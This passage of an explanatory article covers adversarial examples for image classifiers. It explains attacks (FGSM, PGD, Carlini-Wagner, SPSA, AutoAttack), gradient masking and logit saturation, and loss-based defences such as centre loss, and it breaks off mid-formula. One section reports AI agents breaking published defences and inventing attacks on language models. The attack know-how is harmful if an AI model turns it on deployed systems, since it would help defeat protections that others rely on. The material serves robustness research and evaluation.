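# Loss functions for adversarial robustness: class compactness, margins and logit constraints

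## Adversarial examples, logits and margins

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the picture "cat" now labels it "truck", often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have been proposing defences, and breaking most of them, ever since. Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, involves attacking the network throughout training and fitting it to the attacked images. It is slow and makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. Some researchers have therefore tried a faster approach that leaves the training images unchanged and alters only the loss, the number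 that training tries to reduce.

Whether that can work depends on a few quantities inside the classifier, which are easiest to understand by following one image through it.

### From pixels to a loss

Take a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes. It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier's input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network's layers turn x into a shorter list of numbers, the features h(x). The last layer then computes one score for each class i, as a weighted sum of the features:

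zᵢ = wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ

These raw scores are the logits. The predicted class is simply the one with the largest logit. To get probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class t:

loss = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and the true class is cat. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others, which here is 3 − 1 = 2. A positive margin means the prediction is correct.

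Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Multiplying every logit by ten, however, makes them 30, 10 and 0, which raises the probability of "cat" to within about two billionths of 1 and reduces the loss almost to zero. The ranking of the classes doesn't change for any image, so the loss can fall sharply while the classifier's decisions stay the same.

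### The budget and the attacks

Adversarial examples are defined relative to a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), because an attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition: x′ is an adversarial example for a correctly classified x if the largest logit at x′ belongs to a wrong class, x′ lies within distance ε of x, and x′ is still a valid image.

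Measuring distance requires choosing a norm. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and it is the most common choice for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Under that budget, all 3,072 values in an image may change at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks are the harder test for a defence. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

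The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value must move to raise the loss, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

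The attack takes one gradient computation and one step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

One step is crude, because the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss at the far end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss at xₖ) )

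Here Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point inside the budget. They restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that, for the networks they examined, no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Later sections describe networks for which this does not hold.

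Instead of fixing the budget, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the wrong answer and look for the smallest change that produces it. For a target class a, their attack minimises

size of δ + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₐ zᵢ − zₐ , 0 )

where δ is the change to the image and the logits are those at x + δ. The second term is zero as soon as the target class has the top score. A binary search finds the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds. The interesting choice is the use of logits. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term, and the version built on cross-entropy did worst, needing changes up to about three times as large as the best version did. Their explanation is that the target's logit climbs in nearly a straight line on the way from the image to the adversarial example. Its probability stays flat at first and then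 shoots up, so the gradient of the probability gives very little guidance at the start, exactly where the attack needs it.

The last of the basic attacks needs no gradient from the network at all. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repurposed an old optimisation method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). The attacker draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, picks a small step η, and queries the network at x + ηv and at x − ηv. If m is the logit margin, then

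[ m(x + ηv) − m(x − ηv) ] / 2η, multiplied by v,

is a noisy estimate of the gradient of m. Each estimate costs two queries, however many pixels the image has. The attacker averages a batch of estimates, steps in the direction that lowers the margin, projects back into the budget, and repeats. Because SPSA measures what happens over a finite step, it can succeed where the exact gradient is useless to an attacker, a condition that researchers call gradient masking.

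### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every allowed change. For the most common kind of network, checking this exactly for a single image is an NP-complete problem, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so it is infeasible for networks of any interesting size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

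If the attack finds an adversarial example for an image, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have been too weak. The images that survive the attack therefore include every robust image and possibly some others, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof.

Accuracy under a given attack is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and stronger attacks can lower that bound. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM at 8/255, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points, and other attacks might reduce accuracy below 45.8%.

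Here the attacks roughly agree and the error is modest, but it can be much larger. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a network's true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack achieves *obscurity*, and they found that it accounted for nearly all of the reported robustness of some published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Researchers therefore now expect a defence to be tested with at least AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks, and preferably also with an attack designed for that defence.

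### Logit margin and input margin

The logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The two are not interchangeable, though much of the appeal of loss-based defences comes from treating one as a stand-in for the other. A classifier with no hidden layers illustrates the difference.

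For such a classifier, the gap between the logit for "cat" and the logit of its closest rival is a linear function of the pixels, g(x) = w · x + b. Say that g = 2 at the cat photograph. If an attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε, the most that g can fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + … . That sum is the slope of g in the L∞ norm. Let it be 100. The decision boundary is where g reaches zero, so its distance from the photograph is

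input margin = logit margin / slope = 2 / 100 = 0.02

The budget is 0.031, so the boundary lies inside it. An attacker who spends the whole budget lowers g by 3.14, to −1.14, and the picture is no longer a cat. (FGSM finds this attack in its single step, because for a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere.)

A slope of 100 spread over 3,072 values is an average weight of only 0.033, so no single pixel has much influence. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because thousands of tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to one large change in the score. With random noise, the changes mostly cancel. If the weights are all about the same size and each pixel value moves up or down by 0.031 at random, g typically shifts by about 0.06. The classifier would therefore look stable under noise but fail under an attack limited to the same change per pixel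 value.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the logit margin to 20 and the slope to 1,000, so the boundary is still 0.02 away. Halving the original classifier's slope while keeping the logit margin at 2 moves the boundary out to 2 / 50 = 0.04, so no attack within the budget of 8/255 can succeed. Doubling the logit margin at an unchanged slope would have the same effect, because the distance to the boundary depends on the ratio of logit margin to slope.

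| Classifier | Logit margin | Slope | Distance to boundary | Safe at 8/255 (0.031)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | No |
| All logits × 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | No |
| Slope halved | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | Yes |

Robustness also depends on the norm. With equal-sized weights, the original classifier's boundary is about 1.1 away in Euclidean distance, well outside the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The classifier is then robust on this photograph in L2 but not in the other norm.

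A deep network is not linear, and its slope varies from place to place, but dividing the margin by the largest slope still gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Let m be the margin at an input, and let K be the most that the gap between the true class's logit and any rival's can change per unit of change in the input. After a change δ, the margin is at least m − K‖δ‖, which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m / K. The boundary is therefore at least m / K away. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves a version for Euclidean distance that uses L, the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector, and gives a safe distance of m / (√2 · L). The factor of √2 accounts for one logit falling while another rises.

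L is hard to find. Multiplying the slopes of the separate layers gives a valid but very loose upper limit. For an ordinary network, the limit Tsuzuku and colleagues computed was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, so the guaranteed distance was tiny even where the real boundary may have been much further away.

Cross-entropy contains no term for the slope. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that cross-entropy is one of several losses that in effect enlarge the logit margin, and that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger input margin. Brau and colleagues argue more bluntly that a large margin is no evidence of robustness without a known and small Lipschitz constant. This is right about guarantees, but a new loss might still happen to lower the slope, which we could only find out by measuring.

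### Adversarial training and the wish to avoid it

Adversarial training does not deal with margin and slope separately. It goes straight for the worst case. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem, with θ standing for the network's weights:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, t) ]

The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the resulting adversarial examples. For each batch of images, PGD generates new adversarial examples, and the optimizer then updates the weights once to reduce the loss on those examples. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the procedure comes with no guarantee.

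With 7 PGD steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations, where ordinary training takes one. Using a single FGSM step avoids most of the extra computation but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, a known failure in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026, *SORA*).

Adversarially trained models also tend to have lower clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images that a network classifies correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. At the 8/255 budget, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. This loss affects users even if no one ever attacks the model.

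A loss that gave the same robustness using only clean images would avoid most of this computation. The ordinary forward pass already produces the features and logits, so a term that pulls features together, widens the gap between classes or keeps the logits small adds very little computation. But such a term is evaluated only at the training images, and an adversarial example lies a short distance away from one. Unless the term also limits how quickly the network's outputs change over that distance, the network can satisfy it with a change that, like multiplying every logit by ten, adds no robustness.

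## How a training loss can make attacks fail without making the network robust

Multiplying every logit by ten leaves all of a network's adversarial examples in place, but it can stop an attacker from finding them. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and that gradient depends on the scale of the logits even though the network's decisions don't. So if a network trained with a new loss has high accuracy under PGD, it may be robust, or PGD may have failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

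This failure is called *gradient masking*. Athalye and colleagues use an earlier definition, under which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. They reserve the term *obfuscated gradients* for defences whose design makes this unavoidable, for instance by passing the input through a non-differentiable filter or randomising it. Of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

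A defence that changes only the training loss adds no filter or randomness, so at test time the network is an ordinary differentiable one and anyone can compute its gradient. Any gradient masking therefore comes from the trained weights. This can happen in two main ways. The output probabilities can come so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes, or the loss around each image can become so uneven that following the gradient doesn't help an attack find an adversarial example.

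### Saturation

Cross-entropy for the true class t is −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). When one logit zᵢ rises slightly, the logarithm rises at the rate exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just the probability pᵢ. The loss therefore changes at the rate pᵢ for a wrong class and pₜ − 1 for the true class. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

∇ₓ loss = (pₜ − 1) ∇ₓzₜ + Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the quantity 1 − pₜ is the total probability of the wrong classes, and the terms can be regrouped:

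∇ₓ loss = Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − zₜ)

Each term is the direction in which one wrong class gains on the true class, weighted by that wrong class's probability. An attacker needs these directions, but the weights add up to only 1 − pₜ, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as pₜ approaches 1.

In exact arithmetic, tiny gradients would not stop an L∞ attack such as FGSM or PGD, because these attacks use only the gradient's sign. But computers usually calculate gradients in 32-bit floating-point, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so gradients far below that are rounded to zero and lose their sign.

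If the logits for the cat photograph were instead 300 for cat, 100 for dog and 0 for truck, the probability of "dog" would be about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, because its logit is 200 below that of "cat". In 32-bit arithmetic, that rounds to zero. The probability of "truck" also rounds to zero, and that of "cat" rounds to exactly 1. Every weight in the gradient is then zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point however many steps it takes, and the reported "robust accuracy" is actually accuracy under random noise.

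Dividing the logits by 100 restores the previous section's values of 3, 1 and 0, which give a usable gradient. The rescaled network classifies every image as the original does, so an attacker can use its gradients to find adversarial examples that also work against the original.

Arithmetic errors start well before a gap of 200. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures of cross-entropy attacks to rounding as well as to numbers too small to store. At a gap of 20, the rival's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a 32-bit number can hold. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so pₜ rounds to 1 and the weight pₜ − 1 rounds to zero. A program that computes the gradient this way loses the part that lowers the true class's score but keeps the part that raises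 the rival's.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, was an early case. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, a designer trains a "teacher" network with a softmax that first divides the logits by a large number T, the temperature. The designer then trains a second network of the same shape on the teacher's probabilities, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 for use. The second network learns to produce logits large enough to offset the division, but they are no longer divided at test time. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), the defence beat every attack known when it appeared. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) changed the attack to divide the logits by T before computing the gradient. With that change, the distilled network was no more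 secure than a standard one.

Croce and Hein ran a cleaner version of the same test on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and counted the zeros in the gradient. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits, with no other change, made the measurement of robustness much more accurate.

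On the full test set, the network classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. An improved PGD that still used cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Yu and colleagues later found nearly the same difference by changing only the loss inside PGD, with accuracy at 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the logit margin. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, which is close to the lower results, and the network does seem to have some real robustness. A network can have both masked gradients and real robustness, which is one reason a single suspicious result doesn't settle how robust a defence is.

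Loss-based defences are especially prone to saturation. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by enlarging the logits long after the network classifies every training image correctly. A new loss that requires wider gaps between classes, with no limit on scale, further encourages larger logits.

### A rough loss surface

Rescaling doesn't help when the gradient is large but leads the attack to the wrong place. PGD climbs the loss from its starting point and stops making progress at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss. It reaches the decision boundary if the loss rises steadily towards it, but when there are many local maxima around the image, most runs end at one of them with the prediction still "cat".

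The attack's step size then matters a great deal. Small steps lead to the nearest local maximum of the loss, while large steps get past small maxima but can also jump over a narrow region in which the network errs. The best step size differs from network to network, so an evaluation that uses a default setting may have the wrong one.

The number of restarts also affects how robust a network appears. Suppose a run from a random starting point has a 2% chance of finding an adversarial example for an image. A single run will then make the image look robust 98% of the time, but a hundred independent runs will all fail only 13% of the time. A set of such images could therefore appear almost entirely robust or mostly vulnerable, depending on the number of restarts.

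A training loss can accidentally distort the loss surface so that gradient attacks become difficult without the network becoming robust. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reports this for two losses that restrict the logits. The paper recommends a grid search over PGD's settings with many random restarts. Restarts made little difference on the networks that Mądry and colleagues examined, but they can determine whether an attack succeeds on networks trained with these losses.

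Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020) deliberately gave their network a rough loss surface. Their defence changes the activation function rather than the loss. Each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that a tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient gives almost no information about the loss farther from the image. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but attacks that did not rely on the gradient reduced it to a small fraction of that figure.

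Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, describes another cause, *imbalanced gradients*, where one term of the attacker's loss has a much larger gradient than another and misdirects the attack. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings, so the problem isn't confined to networks trained only on clean images.

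### How AutoAttack works

A careful attacker would try several losses, step sizes and starting points against every new defence. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to do a fixed amount of this testing without tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and blends each new step with a quarter of the previous move. At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps and then at shorter intervals. Auto-PGD halves the step size in either of two cases:

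- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD returns to the best point found so far. It therefore searches widely at first and later more closely around that point. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks. Using cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly defences on which PGD worked best with a fixed step so large that the attack became a kind of informed random search, which suggests that their loss surfaces are rough.

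The first Auto-PGD attack maximises cross-entropy and the second a loss that Croce and Hein devised to avoid saturation, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( zₜ − maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, and the numerator is the logit margin. DLR is −2/3 both for logits of 3, 1 and 0 and for logits of 300, 100 and 0, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally. Adding a constant to all the logits also leaves DLR unchanged, because the constant cancels in both. Neither change affects the network's decisions. The gradient of DLR is also the same for the original and the rescaled network.

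DLR becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image. Its denominator also steers the attack towards points where the top two classes have similar logits and the third is much lower, which is where the decision is most likely to change. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen wrong class, and tries nine such classes for each image.

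The plain logit margin, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, has no exponentials, so ordinary saturation does not affect it. It still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. In their comparison, the logit margin did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, instead of raising a loss within a fixed size limit. It uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, repeating the linear calculation from the previous section from point to point. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image, checks the network's scores and keeps the changes that help, for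 up to 5,000 queries. It never computes a gradient, so gradient masking can't affect it.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the designers reported. The difference was over 10 percentage points for 13 networks and over 30 for 8. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which used 180 restarts of 200 steps. All nine randomised defences also scored lower than reported. The most robust networks all used variations on adversarial training.

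Running all four attacks matters because each fails badly on some network. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was 89 points behind the best attack on a network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss, which the next section covers. The largest gap was about 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and below 12 for Auto-PGD on DLR, the most dependable of the four.

The table gives five CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's evaluation. Of those not yet discussed, Wang and Zhang (2019) trained theirs with a variant of adversarial training, and Chan and colleagues (2020) regularised their network's input gradients. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

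| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
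| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other on Mądry and colleagues' network. Only the cross-entropy attack fails on the saturated network. On the network with the rough surface, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and Square Attack does better than either version of Auto-PGD.

AutoAttack remains a standard measure of robustness, used for example in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). But Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, and their own results show that stronger attacks are possible. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts against Xiao and colleagues' defence, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is also slow: Xie, Zheng and colleagues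 (2024) note in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that running it often takes longer than training the network.

A fixed set of attacks can also miss a mistake in the defence's own code. Sabre, a defence that filters images before classifying them, had withstood five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke the defence. Sabre's designers replied that they had considered attacks built specifically for it out of scope.

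### Warning signs

Some results are impossible or nearly impossible if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues describe the first five below, and the sixth follows from Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment.

- **One step beats many.** A many-step attack has all the options of a one-step attack and more, so a worse result means that it has probably got stuck at a local maximum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests plotting the loss after each step, because a working attack should make progress at most of them.
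- **Black-box beats white-box.** A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient, and so should do at least as well. If the attack without gradients does better, the gradients are misleading. Atzmon and colleagues' network shows this clearly, with 47.99% accuracy under Square Attack and 79.67% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
- **An attack with no limit fails.** An attacker who may change the image freely can replace it altogether, so accuracy should fall to zero. It needn't take a very large budget to see the problem. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at an L∞ budget of 0.5 any image can become a plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess.
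- **A larger budget doesn't help.** Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one. Accuracy that stays level as the budget grows substantially is a sign that the attack has stalled.
- **Random guessing finds what the gradient missed.** If trying 100,000 random points within the budget turns up an adversarial example and PGD does not, the gradient is worse than useless as a guide.
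- **Rescaling the logits changes the score.** Dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the true robust accuracy exactly as it was. Any change in the measured figure comes from the attack.

These checks take little compute, and a defence that fails one must be tested with a better attack before anyone can trust its reported accuracy. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because the checks all test whether attacks behave sensibly, and attacks usually do so against an ordinary network with no defence. Chan and colleagues' network has almost no robustness, yet it passes the black-box check by a wide margin, since Square Attack leaves 71.43% accuracy and Auto-PGD leaves 2.06%.

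A defence can also mask gradients partially, so that every attack weakens but their order stays the same. For Wang and Zhang's network, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 59.09% accuracy, close to the 58.6% they reported, and Square Attack left 64.22%, which is the expected order. A researcher who ran only those two attacks would have had no reason to suspect masking, yet the true robust accuracy is at most 29.35%. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case.

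Even adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of a particular defence, can miss that defence's weaknesses. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some attempt at an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

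Some evaluations had a more basic fault, which Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent loss. A higher value of the attacker's loss did not mean a more successful attack, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. Cross-entropy has a mild form of this problem. Suppose that, with ten classes, one altered image gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The loss is 0.92 and the prediction is still correct. Another altered image gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is 0.71, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image. The logit margin avoids this problem because it is negative exactly when a wrong class has a higher logit than the true class.

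### Cheaper attacks and automated ones

Recent work on attack losses has mostly tried to match AutoAttack's accuracy with less computation. Yu and colleagues build the rescaling test into the attack. They start from an earlier loss that divides the logits by the gap between the two largest before applying cross-entropy, and treats that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. Logits of 300, 100 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the gradient no longer vanishes. Their own version recalculates the best scale at every step. This scale is intermediate because the probabilities saturate if the logits are too large, and the gradient shrinks with the logits if they are too small.

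Against one strong CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of this attack left 65.95% accuracy, compared with 65.87% for AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps. On the saturated Atzmon network, it left 40.12%. It is not a complete substitute for AutoAttack, because on another CIFAR-10 network it left 47.05% accuracy while AutoAttack left 39.76%.

Xie and colleagues use the gap between probabilities instead of logits, so the attacker maximises the largest wrong probability minus pₜ. The gradient of this loss is a weighted mixture of two gradients, one that lowers the true class's probability and one that raises the probability of the most likely wrong class. An attack using this loss outperformed other single attacks on leading adversarially trained networks. However, the loss uses the same probabilities as cross-entropy, and its gradient also goes to zero as pₜ approaches 1. On a heavily saturated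 network, an attacker would still have to rescale the logits first.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) combines losses even more simply, using cross-entropy to initialise Auto-PGD and DLR for the main run. On one CIFAR-10 network, this attack left 67.67% accuracy, and a refined version left 67.44%. The targeted attack, which tries many wrong classes, left 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds instead of about 275. Using the losses in the opposite order left 69.55%. These differences are small because the networks have real robustness. The choice of loss can matter far more on a network that masks its gradients.

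None of these methods can determine on its own why a particular defence resists attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but language models have since begun to do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, can break 51 implementations of published defences. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean inputs. The benchmark also includes 24 defences rewritten as tidy exercises for students.

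The agent gets the defended network to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and extends that to a many-step attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. Many failures came from awkward code, which is less of an obstacle for a defence that changes only the loss, since the finished network is already differentiable. Failures at the later stages are more relevant to these defences. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps along the gradient but never worked out how to repair it.

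Stronger models soon did better. In the final conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences. Those models are well over a year old, so the figures are best taken as a lower limit on what agents can do.

Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they repeatedly propose, program and test new attack algorithms against language models, and the resulting attacks beat more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* argues that any evaluation of a defence should include at least this kind of search. The search would be inexpensive for image classifiers, since the language model cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in Carlini and colleagues' first experiments.

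## Gathering each class's features around a centre

Cross-entropy affects a network's features only through the logits. As long as "cat" gets the top score, the features of the cat photographs can spread over a wide region, and some can be close to the features of dogs. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) call this closeness the main reason adversarial examples exist. *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* attributes the problem to the softmax layer and adds a loss term that makes each class more compact. If this diagnosis is right, a network that packs each class into a tight cluster, far from the others, should be hard to attack, because a small change to an image would no longer move its features into another class.

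Several losses produce such clusters on ordinary images. Independent attacks have since reduced the best-known examples to almost no robust accuracy.

### Centre loss

Wen and colleagues introduced centre loss in 2016, for recognising faces. Each class j has a centre cⱼ, which is a point in the space of features. The loss for an image of class t is half the squared distance from its features h to the centre of its class:

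centre loss = ½ ‖h − cₜ‖²

After each training batch, a class's centre moves towards the average of that class's features in the batch. If the batch holds n images of the class and the update rate is α, the centre moves α · n / (n + 1) of the way, so it moves less when n is small.

Centre loss on its own has a useless solution in which the network maps every image to the same point, the centres move there too, and the loss is zero. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that training this way does shrink the features and centres to zero. Designers therefore add centre loss to cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart, and choose a weight to balance the two.

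The combination still has a loophole. Halving every feature and every centre while doubling the weights in the last layer cuts centre loss to a quarter of its value but leaves the logits unchanged for every possible image, attacked or not. Like multiplying the logits by ten, this lowers the loss without adding robustness.

Centre loss gave almost no protection in practice. Pang and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255. The network kept 3.6% accuracy with cross-entropy alone and 4.3% with centre loss added. They attribute the poor result to the two terms forcing training to trade compactness against separation, so that it can't concentrate on either.

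### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues keep the learned centres, which they call prototypes, and add terms that push the classes apart. For k classes, the journal version of their work, *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, gives the loss for an image of class t as

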